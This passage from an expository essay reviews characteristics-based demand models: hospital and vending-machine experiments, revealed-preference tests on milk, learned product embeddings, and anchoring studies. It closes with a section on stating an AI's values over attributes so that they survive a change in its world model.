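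The machine-learning methods' lead shrank for patients whose options had changed most. The closed hospital in Georgia had treated half of all patients in its area. Every machine-learning method did worse than the logit model for patients with at least a 50% predicted chance of going there had it stayed open. Raval and colleagues think that knowing what patients care about may matter more as the options change. A random forest can learn that people from one postcode usually go to one hospital, but this doesn't help much once that hospital has closed. The logit model can still predict that they will prefer the next-nearest one. The reversal occurred for one group of patients at one hospital, but it supports Lancaster's reason for estimating tastes for characteristics instead of for particular goods.

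Among the eight demand models in the study of diversion ratios, those that used more information about patients better predicted where each patient would go, but were no better at predicting how many of the closed hospital's patients each remaining hospital would receive.

### Vending machines without Snickers

Conlon and Mortimer (2010), in *Effects of Product Availability*, removed popular snacks from 60 vending machines in Chicago office buildings. This gave them more control over what changed than a disaster would, since a disaster may change many things at once. They ran eight experiments of two to three weeks each, removing one product, such as Snickers or Doritos, in six and a pair in the other two. They compared sales with those in similar weeks when the removed products were available.

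They also simulated each removal with a demand model in which people had different tastes for salt, sugar and fat. The machines sold about 323 Snickers bars in a normal week. In the simulation, removing Snickers led 73 of these buyers to buy nothing, 33 to switch to Peanut M&Ms, and 34 to switch to a group of "energy" products that included crackers and granola bars. In the experiment, weekly sales of Peanut M&Ms rose by 118 and sales of the energy products by 44.

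Sales of the five products that gained most rose by 370 a week, which is more than the number of Snickers normally sold, so demand for some of them must have risen for reasons other than switching. Conlon and Mortimer returned to experiments of this kind in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (2019) and reduced the noise by requiring that removing a product could not raise total sales. But noise probably doesn't fully explain the 2010 results, in which the models generally predicted too little switching to the closest substitutes and too much to other products. The hospital models made the same kind of mistake.

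As with the blue bus, this mistake is likely to make a new good that resembles an existing one look more valuable than it is. Neither the hospital study nor the vending study measured compensating variations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The vending company was more interested in profit. It earned little on each Snickers bar, so it could gain if buyers switched to products with higher margins. The estimated increase in profit from removing Snickers was about $26 a week in the simulation but $2.60 in the experiment.

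The simulations also had an advantage over a real forecast, because Conlon and Mortimer had fitted their models to all the data, including the weeks of the experiments. When they left those weeks out, the estimates for salty snacks and cookies hardly changed, but the estimated variation in people's taste for sugar fell from 5.25 to 2.91. The machines almost always stocked the popular candy bars together, so ordinary sales contained little information about what candy buyers do when one is missing. Without the experiments, an economist would have underestimated how strongly some people prefer sweet snacks, and so how many would switch from one candy bar to another.

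Conlon and Mortimer suggest that the model may also have lacked a relevant characteristic. The data for each product included its calories, sodium, fiber and protein, but not whether it contained peanuts. Snickers, Peanut M&Ms and packets of salted peanuts all contain peanuts but differ in salt, sugar and fat. If some people particularly like peanuts, they will switch between these products more than the nutritional information implies.

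## How are the characteristics chosen, and can the choice be tested?

Lancaster's theory gives no rule for choosing characteristics, so Conlon and Mortimer could only suggest that peanuts belonged on their list. In practice, economists use whatever characteristics they can get from the packaging, the manufacturer or a data supplier.

Even milk can be described by more than one list of characteristics. *A nonparametric characteristics model of the demand for milk* (Andersen, Blow and colleagues, 2003) gives two possible lists for eight kinds of Danish milk. The first has five characteristics: "milkiness" (whatever all milk has in common), 1.5 percent fat, 3.5 percent fat, organic production and taste. It treats each level of fat as a separate property that a milk either has or lacks. The second has three: percentage of fat, organic production and taste.

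The choice of characteristics affects what an economist can predict about a new milk. In the last year of the study, a "mini-milk" with 0.5 percent fat came onto the market. If fat is treated as a quantity, the economist can read the new milk's fat content off the carton and apply consumers' existing tastes to it. But if each level of fat is treated as a separate property, 0.5 percent is a new property, and past purchases don't show what it is worth to consumers.

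But the three-item list cannot be right. Without milkiness as a characteristic, the value of ordinary milk is proportional to its fat. Anyone who buys both skimmed milk (0.1 percent fat) and semi-skimmed (1.5 percent) must then value a liter of semi-skimmed 15 times as highly as a liter of skimmed, yet in Copenhagen skimmed cost 5.1 kroner on average and semi-skimmed 5.3. Prices and purchases can therefore rule out some lists of characteristics.

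### What a list forbids

A characteristics model can rule out purchases that standard theory allows, but Lancaster showed that this requires fewer characteristics than goods. Suppose people care only about milkiness and fat. A liter of any milk has one unit of milkiness. Skimmed milk has no fat, semi-skimmed has one unit per liter, and full-fat has two. A liter of skimmed and a liter of full-fat together therefore have the same characteristics as two liters of semi-skimmed. If the three milks cost 5, 6 and 8 kroner a liter, the first combination costs 13 kroner and the second costs 12. The model rules out buying both skimmed and full-fat at these prices, because a household could save a krone by replacing a liter of each with two liters of semi-skimmed. Standard theory allows the purchase, because the household may like skimmed milk on cereal and full-fat milk in coffee.

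Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, turned this reasoning into a general test. A *revealed-preference test* checks whether any stable set of preferences could have produced a person's purchases, without assuming a formula for her utility. In their version, the economist looks for a price π for each characteristic in each month, which represents what one more unit is worth to that household. If a good has price p and contains amounts a₁, a₂ and so on of the characteristics, the household must satisfy

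p = a₁π₁ + a₂π₂ + … for every good it buys

p ≥ a₁π₁ + a₂π₂ + … for every good it does not buy

The household's choices in different months must also be consistent with one another. Let zₜ be the bundle of characteristics it gets in month t, and πₜ·zₜ the value of that bundle at that month's characteristic prices. Then for any two months s and t,

if πₜ·zₜ ≥ πₜ·zₛ, then πₛ·zₛ ≤ πₛ·zₜ

If a household chose one bundle when another would have cost no more, it must not later choose the other bundle when the first would have cost less. The same rule applies to chains of more than two months.

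A household can break this rule while shopping sensibly by ordinary standards. Suppose skimmed, semi-skimmed and full-fat milk cost 5, 6 and 9 kroner a liter in March, and a household spends 22 kroner on two liters of skimmed and two of semi-skimmed. It gets 4 units of milkiness and 2 of fat, and the prices of the milks it bought imply that it values milkiness at 5 kroner a unit and fat at 1 krone. In April full-fat milk falls to 8 kroner. The household again spends 22 kroner, now on one liter of semi-skimmed and two of full-fat, and gets 3 units of milkiness and 5 of fat. The implied values are now 4 kroner for milkiness and 2 for fat.

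Each month's bundle would have cost 20 kroner at the other month's values, so the household's choice in March implies that it preferred the March bundle, and its choice in April implies the opposite. In March it could have had more fat for 1 krone a unit by replacing skimmed milk with semi-skimmed, but it chose not to. In April it paid 2 kroner a unit. These choices are consistent with standard theory, because the household bought more full-fat milk when the price fell.

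### Milk in Denmark and Britain

Blow and colleagues applied the test to 2,500 Danish households, which scanned everything they bought in 1999 and 2000. They considered six kinds of milk and three characteristics: milkiness, the amount of fat, and organic production. They tested each household separately, so tastes could differ between households in any way.

The scanners recorded prices only for the milks a household bought. If a household buys skimmed and full-fat milk but no semi-skimmed, the economist can't tell whether semi-skimmed would have been cheaper. Blow and colleagues therefore ran the test two ways. The lenient version allows any price, however high, for a milk the household did not buy. The strict version uses the median price that others paid in the same region and month.

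| Version of the test | Consistent with preferences over six milks | Consistent with preferences over three characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2,341 households | 1,891 households |
| Strict | 1,766 households | 1,498 households |

More than four in five households that passed the standard test also passed the one for characteristics. For 1,385 households, Blow and colleagues could calculate what at least some of the characteristics were worth in some months. Organic production was worth about 1 krone a liter on average, but nearly 17 percent of the values were negative. The test allows negative values, but it seems unlikely that so many shoppers would pay to avoid organic milk. An omitted characteristic may be responsible. Container size was not on the list, for example, so a household that bought its organic milk in large, cheap cartons could appear to dislike organic milk.

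The high pass rates are weaker evidence for the list of characteristics than they seem, because a household that only ever buys semi-skimmed milk passes the lenient test whatever is on the list. Polisson (2012), in *Goods versus characteristics*, measured the effect of this kind of leniency using a year of purchases by 5,648 British couples with children. He considered three milks and two characteristics, milkiness and fat. In the strict version, 90 percent of households passed the standard test and 52 percent passed the characteristics test.

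The characteristics model rules out more purchases than standard theory does, so comparing pass rates alone puts it at a disadvantage. Polisson therefore subtracted from each model's pass rate the share of all affordable purchases that the model would have allowed. Standard theory allowed about 86 percent of them, so it scored 0.04, while the characteristics model allowed almost none and scored 0.52.

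Polisson found that this advantage for characteristics came entirely from their number. With only two characteristics, a household should hardly ever buy all three milks in a month, whereas purchases drawn at random from within its budget nearly always include all three. When he took as given which milks each household bought each month, the scores were 0.029 for standard theory and 0.022 for characteristics. (His method slightly understates the second figure.) Any theory in which households keep to one or two kinds of milk might have done as well. His results give little reason to think that fat content in particular guides their choices.

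### Computers that nobody should have bought

A simple comparison of products can also show that a list of characteristics fails. Benkard and Bajari had data on 695 desktop computers sold in American shops in December 1999, with 19 characteristics for each, including processor speed, memory and monitor size. For 357 of the computers, another available model was better on the listed characteristics and cost less. If buyers want more of every characteristic, no taste weights can explain why anyone bought those 357 computers.

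One explanation is that the list of characteristics was incomplete. Benkard and Bajari added an unobserved characteristic and inferred its amount from prices. In effect, they ranked each computer by price among computers with the same specifications, so one priced higher than 80 percent of that group got a value of 0.8. An expensive computer with poor specifications therefore gets a high value, which gives consumers a reason to buy it.

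This reason could be real, because better construction or a trusted brand would raise a computer's price without appearing among the 19 characteristics. Benkard and Bajari found that people who valued memory and speed highly also tended to value the unobserved characteristic highly, as one would expect if it represented quality.

However, some buyers may not have known about the better and cheaper computer. Even with the unobserved characteristic, the model implied that a typical computer would lose most of its sales if its price rose by 1 percent. As in their earlier work, Benkard and Bajari attributed this to the assumption that every buyer knew about every product. When they kept only the 24 best-selling computers, the typical loss fell to about 11 percent. If ignorance explains some of the 357 cases, then part of what they called an unobserved characteristic is not a property of the computers.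 The cases prove that the model was wrong somewhere, but the fault may not be an incomplete list of characteristics.

The distinction matters when a maker launches a new computer. If the missing characteristic is sturdy construction, the maker can build it into the new model and buyers will pay for it. But if the value is high because buyers don't know about cheaper rivals, it may disappear once a website compares prices.

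### Discovery or leftover error

Adding unobserved characteristics is risky because, with enough of them, the model rules out nothing that standard theory allows. Blow and colleagues proved this for households that buy every good in every period. If such a household passes the standard test but fails the characteristics test, some set of extra characteristics will always make it pass. With six milks and three listed characteristics, it generally takes three extra ones, so that there are as many characteristics as milks.

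They also showed that two common practices have the same effect. One is to give each product a characteristic of its own, which Gorman discussed in 1956 and suggested keeping "small". The other is to use a single unobserved characteristic whose amount in each product can change between periods, as Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes did in their work on cars. The economist can then attribute any gap between a product's price and the value of its listed characteristics to a change in the unobserved one.

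The claim that there is a single extra characteristic, in amounts that stay fixed over time, is much stronger because it can turn out to be false. Blow and colleagues describe a way to search for such a characteristic, which might represent quality, but report no results from it for the Danish households. We therefore don't know how many of the 609 households that failed the lenient test would have passed with one characteristic added.

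An unobserved characteristic is more likely to be a discovery if it helps predict something the economist did not use to infer it. If he infers the quality of each computer from December's prices, those estimates should also help explain which computers people switch between in January. A characteristic he has to re-estimate every month is probably absorbing error. The best evidence comes from finding the missing property and measuring it. Conlon and Mortimer's suggestion about peanuts is easy to check, because anyone can record which snacks contain them and see whether the predictions improve.

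### Learning characteristics from text and pictures

Economists can use neural networks to extract characteristics from product text and pictures instead of guessing what is missing, as Bajari and colleagues did to predict clothing prices. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) applied the idea to demand in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, using networks that others had already trained. A network gives each product an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and similar products get similar numbers. A standard statistical method then finds the few dimensions along which products in a category differ most. The economist uses these dimensions in a demand model in place of listed characteristics and allows tastes for them to vary from person to person.

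To test the method, Compiani and colleagues asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books at randomly assigned prices. They then removed the chosen book and asked each person to choose again. They fitted their models only to the first choices, then used the models to predict the second choices. The hand-made list of characteristics included genre, year of publication and length. The table shows how much each set of characteristics reduced the error in predicting which books people switched to, compared with a plain logit model.

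| Source of the characteristics | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Titles | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 7.0% |
| Hand-made list | 11.7% |
| Publishers' descriptions | 17% |
| Customer reviews | 23% |

Learned characteristics worked better than the hand-made list only when they came from descriptions or reviews. Adding the listed characteristics or the cover images to the review-based model did not improve it, which suggests that the reviews already contained the relevant information. The reviews yielded two useful dimensions, one separating fiction from non-fiction and the other separating kinds of fiction.

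The improvement was uneven across books. Of the people who first chose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*, 35 percent switched to another self-help book, *Don't Believe Everything You Think*. The plain logit model predicted 14 percent, the model based on the hand-made list 22 percent, and the model based on reviews 27 percent. But of those who first chose the fantasy novel *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King*, 28 percent switched to another book in the same series, while the model based on reviews predicted only 10 percent and the one based on the hand-made list 12 percent.

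Compiani and colleagues think this failure arose because the first choices contained too little information about how strongly readers of some books preferred similar ones. The learned dimensions did not cause the failure, since they placed the two fantasy novels close together. Even with a good list of characteristics, the economist still has to estimate consumers' tastes for them.

The test was also small, with only ten books and a list of three characteristics. Compiani and colleagues then studied 40 product categories on Amazon, and for four kinds of electronics they collected longer lists of 13 to 20 characteristics. In all four, text or images explained purchases better than the lists did. But these comparisons only measure how well the models fitted actual purchases, because nobody had recorded the buyers' second choices.

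Someone still has to choose the source of the characteristics, much as someone previously had to choose the list. Titles worked best for blouses, reviews for shirts, and pictures for Xbox games, although one might expect pictures to work best for clothes and text for video games. Compiani and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of data and keeping whichever fits past choices best.

Characteristics can also come from people's judgments. Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2025), in *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, asked people online whether one breakfast cereal is more like a second or a third. A computer can use many such answers to draw a map that places similar cereals close together. Each cereal's coordinates can then replace its listed characteristics in a demand model. The map may capture what Hausman thought no list could describe about Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, since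 people can judge that two cereals are alike without saying in what respect.

### Products that nobody has bought

Some learned characteristics are available only for products that people have already bought. McClure (2024), in *Using Online Default Recommendation Data for Differentiated Product Demand Estimation*, built a map of hotels from the alternatives that a booking site recommends alongside each one. Because the site recommends hotels that people commonly choose, a hotel that has not opened cannot be placed on the map. Customer reviews, the best source in the book experiment, also don't exist until people have bought the product.

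Pictures and descriptions can exist before a product launches, and the networks can process them. Compiani and colleagues suggest using marketing material or early listings from retailers. The result then depends on how the seller presents the product. If a publisher gave a self-help book a dark cover with swords and golden roses, a model based on images would place it nearer to the fantasy novels, although its contents had not changed. Compiani and colleagues warn that their method relies on correlations between embeddings and choices, so it is less suitable for predicting the effects of a product redesign.

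Similarity judgments are more promising in this respect because a researcher can show people a prototype and ask which existing products it resembles. Their answers may change after they use the prototype.

Even with reliable coordinates, a new book, like a planned hospital, has no constant for its general appeal. Its position on the map may therefore show which books it would take readers from, but not how many readers it would attract.

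The map can also miss what is most unusual about a new product, because its dimensions are the ones along which existing products differ. If all ten books in the experiment had been on paper, no dimension would have separated paper books from audiobooks. A program could still use the first audiobook's cover and description to place it on the map, but its position would not reflect that people can listen to it while driving.

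In the book experiment, Compiani and colleagues removed books but never introduced one, so they did not directly test whether the chosen characteristics predict demand for a new good. A closer test would fit the model to choices among nine books, assign the tenth its characteristics using only its cover and description, and then offer it for sale.

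## Do existing tastes reach characteristics that people have never met?

Before the first audiobook goes on sale, a forecaster has no estimated taste weight for listening to a book while driving. A driver who hears about audiobooks for the first time may already value hearing a story in traffic, because that value follows from things she has long cared about. In that case, she only has to learn what an audiobook is like. Or she may form that value only when she meets the product and has to decide whether to buy it.

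If the value exists before the launch, a forecaster can find it by giving people enough information and asking them. If people form the value when they encounter the product, the forecaster has nothing to find beforehand, and the value may depend on accidents such as the first price they see.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, write that economists have traditionally assumed that preferences already exist, while some psychologists think people construct them from the task and context of the choice. According to the paper, most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct their preferences when they are new to a domain.

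People can make up a value on the spot and then stick to it, so consistent choices don't show that they already had one. A better test is to give two groups the same full experience of something unfamiliar, but show each group a different irrelevant cue. If people already have a value, the cue should matter little once they know what the experience is like, and any effect should fade as they get more of it. If they form the value on the spot, the two groups may continue to value the experience differently.

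### The price of an unpleasant noise

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran such a test with an annoying noise. A noise has no market price to copy, and a short sample tells the listener almost everything about it. They played a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students. They asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again if paid 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no number.

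Each participant then stated, nine times, the smallest payment she would accept to hear the noise for another 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each time, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than her figure, she heard the noise and received that price. If it was lower, she did neither. Her best strategy was therefore to state her true minimum.

People who had started with 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had started with 10. The gap showed no sign of narrowing over the nine rounds. Yet participants in both groups asked for more when the duration was longer. The overall averages were 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute, and the ratios between these amounts were about the same whichever number people had started with. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

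If the ratios stay the same while the level rises, each extra second must also cost more, so the starting number changes the taste weight itself. An economist who saw only how the payments rose with the length of the noise would mistake this weight for a stable taste for quiet. The effect is clearest in a version in which groups of six to eight students bid against one another in an auction. Between the 10-second and the 60-second noise, the average bid rose by about 0.9 cents per extra second among students who had started with 10 cents, and by 3.3 cents among those who had started with a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together over time, but groups with different starting numbers did not converge.

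| What participants valued | Starting number | Average answer after the low number | Average answer after the high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 10 to 60 seconds | 10¢ or 50¢ | 39.8¢ | 59.6¢ |
| Noise of 100 to 600 seconds | Digits of social security number | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Noise of 10 to 60 seconds, in an auction | 10¢ or $1 | 43¢ | $1.30 |
| The first of three different noises | 10¢ or 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 72.8¢ |
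| An unpleasant drink, in seconds of noise | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

Participants might have taken the experimenters' number as a hint, for example about the risk to their hearing. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 90 students turn the first three digits of their own social security numbers into a price. Students with high numbers still asked for 62 percent more than students with low ones.

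The order of the questions mattered too. Students who priced the 600-second noise first wanted $5.16 for it, while those who priced shorter noises before it wanted $7.15. For the 100-second noise, the figures were $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. The students seem to have chosen their first price with little regard for the length of the noise, and then adjusted sensibly from there.

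Another experiment, with 44 students, compared the effects of early and late numbers. Each student heard three different noises, paired with 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everybody had seen the same three numbers. Students who had started with 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45. If the students had treated the numbers as information, the order should not have mattered.

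After pricing the long noises, students ranked the experience against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. Their starting numbers, which came from their social security numbers, had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise. The students apparently knew roughly how unpleasant it was but not how to convert that into dollars.

The problem also arises without money. At Berkeley, Ariely and colleagues gave 59 people a taste of Gatorade mixed with vinegar and a sample of the noise. They asked half of them whether they would prefer a medium-sized drink or one minute of noise, and the other half about three minutes. Afterwards, the first half was willing to endure an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second half 162 seconds. A taste weight is this kind of exchange rate, and asking about three minutes instead of one roughly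 doubled it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it.

Ariely and colleagues' explanation gives existing values some role. They imagine a woman who would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine, and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would buy the average wine for $25, and for whatever reason she says yes. To be consistent, she must then value both wines at $25 or more, and the rare one more highly. A forecaster who knew her ranges could predict that she would refuse the average wine at $35 and buy it at $4, but not whether she would buy it at $25. The range is presumably wider for a characteristic she has never met.

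### Weaker effects in later studies

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents on average, and those who had started with 50 cents asked for 25.2. This difference of 29 percent is a little over half the original one, and a difference at least as large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.253). The difference also depended on a rule from the original study that counted every answer above 100 cents as 101. Without the rule, the two averages were almost identical. The original data for this experiment are lost, so nobody can reanalyze them.

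Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna results were too imprecise to count as a failure. The results are compatible with no effect, but also with a percentage effect much larger than the original. Nearly half of the Bologna students' answers were 10 cents or less, so a low starting number had little room to reduce them. The length of the noise also affected answers less in Bologna than in the original, and relative to that smaller effect, the starting number mattered about as much as before. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with his own students every year, most recently with a ticket to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and finds the effect.

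Larger collections of studies suggest that starting numbers do affect what people will pay, but less than the original experiments indicated. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on what people will pay as inconsistent, although starting numbers reliably affect factual estimates. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect overall, which was larger when the starting number was not random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, found a large effect in general but a smaller one, or none, for random numbers. It also associates financial incentives with weaker effects, whereas Li and colleagues found that incentives made no discernible difference.

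Only a plainly random number tests whether a person's value is arbitrary, because a number that somebody has chosen may carry information that a person with an existing but vague value could reasonably use. Random numbers have weaker effects than chosen ones, so the doubling and tripling of prices in some of the original experiments is a poor guide to how arbitrary people's values usually are. But a weak effect would not prove that people arrived with a value already formed, because they could also construct one from other things, such as the products on the same shelf.

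### Showing people the future before asking

Marketing researchers have mostly treated the problem as one of missing information. In *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994) developed *information acceleration*, a method that uses a computer to show people a simulated future market and then asks what they would buy. They tried it on an electric car that a manufacturer was considering for 1995. The car had new levels of familiar characteristics, such as quietness, and some new ones, such as a recharging time of four to eight hours and the risk of being stranded with a flat battery.

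Researchers interviewed 587 people in Los Angeles in 1991. The 284 who considered the electric car first read about events projected for the coming years and saw newspaper articles on pollution and charging stations. On a computer, they could walk around the car, question a salesperson, read a magazine review and watch actors playing other customers. They then drove an ordinary car that engineers had converted to electric power.

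Urban and colleagues measured exaggeration by taking other participants through the same steps for a Toyota already on sale. The forecast for the Toyota was 10 percent too high. A third set of participants considered a fuel-efficient petrol car, and half of them saw the articles about the future first. The articles raised the estimated chance of buying by 26 percent. The researchers could not tell whether people would really be more likely to buy the car in the future described, or whether the articles had only made them more inclined to give environmentally friendly answers. The manufacturer's managers decided to treat half of the increase as exaggeration.

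This leaves the original question open, because the articles may have helped people discover what they would want in 1995, or may have created a preference that lasted only as long as the interview. Sales could have helped show which was true, but the manufacturer postponed the car because the study and other research suggested it would lose money.

Urban, Hauser and colleagues (1995), in *Information Acceleration*, tested the method in other markets. People who viewed a Buick sports car in a computer showroom said they were about as likely to buy it as people who saw the real car. Doctors who watched a simulated technician discuss a blood-testing machine gave nearly the same answers as doctors who discussed it with their own technician. These tests show that a simulation can replace a short visit or conversation, but not whether people will feel the same after months of use. Urban and colleagues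 suggest that judging a radically new computer keyboard might take a week or more of typing on it.

The best comparison of a forecast with actual sales involved a camera with a new film format. Urban and colleagues forecast its sales in 1992, and it went on sale in August 1993. Up to May 1994, the monthly forecasts were wrong by 27 percent on average. The maker had spent more on advertising than planned and set the price at least 30 percent higher than planned. When the model included these changes, the error fell to 5 percent.

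In May 1994, *Consumer Reports* published a review that criticized the new picture format. The average error of the original forecast then rose to 106 percent, and even the adjusted forecast was wrong by 72 percent. In a small survey of 42 people, those who read the actual review were about a quarter as likely to visit a shop as those who read the milder article from the simulation. Urban and colleagues reduced the later error to 11 percent only by fitting a correction to the sales they were trying to predict.

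The review concerned the characteristic that buyers had not met before. Buyers may have learned something true about the format from the review that the simulation had left out, in which case better information would have improved the forecast. Or they may have had no firm opinion of the format and adopted the magazine's. Sales figures would look the same in either case. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could show half of a group a favorable review and the other half a hostile one, lend everyone the camera for some months, and see whether their valuations converged.

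### Characteristics as means to something else

Taste weights can also change when people's basic wants do not. For example, tastes for computer characteristics rose, probably because of the spread of the internet, Benkard and Bajari thought. Between August 1997 and December 1999, the whole distribution of tastes for processor speed moved sharply upward. In the months between, tastes were more spread out, as if a growing group of buyers had come to value speed more and the rest had then followed.

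Suppose that in 1997 a woman uses her computer for letters and accounts, and a faster processor would save her 5 hours of waiting a year. By 1999 she is online every evening, and the faster processor would save her 20 hours. If an hour is worth $10 to her in both years, the faster processor is worth $50 a year to her in 1997 and $200 in 1999. An economist will find that her taste quadrupled if he defines it as the value she places on processor speed, but that it stayed the same if he defines it as the value she places on her time.

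The increase has other possible explanations besides the internet. Benkard and Bajari's estimates describe the people who bought computers in each month, and the buyers in 1999 may have been different kinds of people from those in 1997. Their logarithmic formula could also have produced some of the increase, since computers were getting faster. But complementary goods probably played some part. Urban and colleagues point out that the first buyers of personal computers found it hard to judge the hardware because the software that would make it useful did not exist yet.

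This suggests that people value many characteristics, such as processor speed, as means to an end. A list that also included the ends, such as saved time, entertainment and contact with friends, would probably have more stable taste weights. It would also help the forecaster revise his forecast. If he learned that twice as many people would soon be online, he could work out how this would change the value of speed, which he could not do from a taste weight for speed alone.

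The drawback is that ends are harder to measure. A computer's speed is printed on the box, but the hours it saves depend on what software people run and how many of their friends have e-mail. In 1997, a forecaster who used ends would have replaced uncertainty about tastes with uncertainty about the characteristics map, because he couldn't have filled in the map for a new computer without predicting the growth of the internet.

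People also do not always have settled weights for even their basic ends. Urban and colleagues say that the electric car created a new dimension of utility, because drivers could fulfill their responsibility to the environment and show their friends that they were doing so. One could equally say that the car served two very old ends, doing one's duty and being well thought of. But we cannot infer from these ends how much driving range people would give up for them. In the study, people rated the electric car highly for its effect on the environment but considered this the least important of eight needs. Similarly, a dislike of unpleasant sounds is as basic as any taste, yet the students in the noise experiments had no firm idea what avoiding one was worth.

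### Where old taste weights have held

Forecasts have been more accurate when people knew both the characteristics and their uses. McFadden's forecast for BART used taste weights from before the railway opened, and Boston families' tastes changed too little between school-choice systems to affect the forecasts much. Urban and colleagues give similar evidence from marketing, where companies test new brands of packaged goods by showing people advertisements and letting them shop in a simulated store. The market share these tests predict is within two percentage points of the actual share about two-thirds of the time.

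McFadden explains this success without assuming that people hold precise values. He accepts that perceptions drive choices and can be volatile, especially when the alternatives are unfamiliar. Commuters, for instance, respond more to parking charges than to the wear on their cars. But people also learn rules that protect them from their own mistakes, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging by eye. With enough practice, they behave roughly as if they had stable tastes, and a simple model predicts their choices well.

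Buyers of an unprecedented product lack practice with it, but tastes can shift even for a familiar characteristic. Computer buyers in 1997 were familiar with processor speed, yet their taste weights for it changed within three years because they were using it for different things. Tastes for time on a bus or distance to school should be steadier, since the uses of a minute or a mile change little from year to year.

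## Can an AI's values be carried to a new world model by stating them over attributes?

A programmer who writes an AI's taste weights by hand can keep them from drifting as the computer buyers' did. But the weights also have to apply after the AI changes its model of the world, and Lancaster's approach suggests a way to arrange this. Let s be a state of the world as the AI's model describes it, and let a(s) list how much of each attribute that state contains. The AI values the state at

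U(s) = V(a(s))

Here V has the role of Lancaster's utility function and a that of his characteristics map. When the AI adopts a new model with states s′, the programmer keeps V and replaces only the map:

U′(s′) = V(a′(s′))

De Blanc's agent, for example, has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If the target is 20 degrees, V could be −(T − 20)², so that 20 degrees scores 0 and 23 degrees scores −9. In the classical model, the function a calculates the temperature T from the movement of atoms. After the change to a quantum model, someone has to find another way to calculate T, but the target and the penalties stay the same.

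Stating values over attributes avoids having to assign a value to every state of the new model, but the difficulty then lies in mapping those states to attributes. The essay *The Pointers Problem* also treats this kind of mapping as the main conceptual obstacle to AI alignment. It argues that people's values concern things they infer rather than directly observe, such as the happiness of strangers, and that the hard part is saying what these things correspond to in the world or in another model.

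AI researchers already write utility functions over attributes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), for example, represents a person's utility as a function of a fixed number of attributes of the world. But nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison with Lancaster's treatment of new goods, so the parallel rests on reasoning and has not been tested directly. The nearest work is *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), by the philosopher de Font-Reaulx. He asks how an AI could learn what people think of outcomes they have never had a chance to react to. For instance, he would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one.

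### Four premises

The argument that the AI's values survive the change has four premises:

1. The list of attributes includes everything that matters.
2. Each attribute still means something in the new model, so that a′ exists and someone can find it.
3. V gives the right values for amounts of an attribute that were out of reach before.
4. The parts of a state do not combine in ways that the map and V leave out.

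An economist valuing a new good relies on the same four assumptions. The snack data did not meet the first, because they left out peanuts. An economist who leaves out an attribute misjudges some sales, but an AI with the same gap in its list may sacrifice the missing attribute to get more of the listed ones.

The second corresponds to filling in the new good's column of the characteristics map, and the third to the problem of new levels. Suppose V's formula for the value of a long life fits people's choices about lives of up to 100 years. The formula also gives a number for a life of 1,000 years, but there are no choices to check it against.

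The fourth assumption fails for Lancaster's dinner party and the two cups of tea. If V depends only on the total happiness in the world, its value is the same however that happiness is divided between people, just as the value of Lancaster's function is the same whichever cup the sugar is in.

Keeping V fixed can also be a mistake, because some attributes are only means to an end. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Miriam values being vaccinated because she does not want the flu. He calculates an outcome's value as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her. If the virus changes and the vaccine only cuts the risk to 9 percent, it is worth 1. An AI that lists "vaccinated" with a fixed weight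 of 6 will now put too much effort into getting her vaccinated. One that lists "free of flu" instead will adjust, as long as its model of the vaccine is right.

De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure makes people's values predictable even for catastrophes that have never happened. He is probably right about scorpions and catastrophes, because almost everything a person cares about counts against them. The structure helps less when an outcome is better in one way and worse in another, because the AI then has to know how much of one basic value Miriam would give up for another. The students in the noise experiments had no settled idea of how much money quiet was worth to them.

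### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's own procedure translates whole states, without using attributes. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to another state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state.

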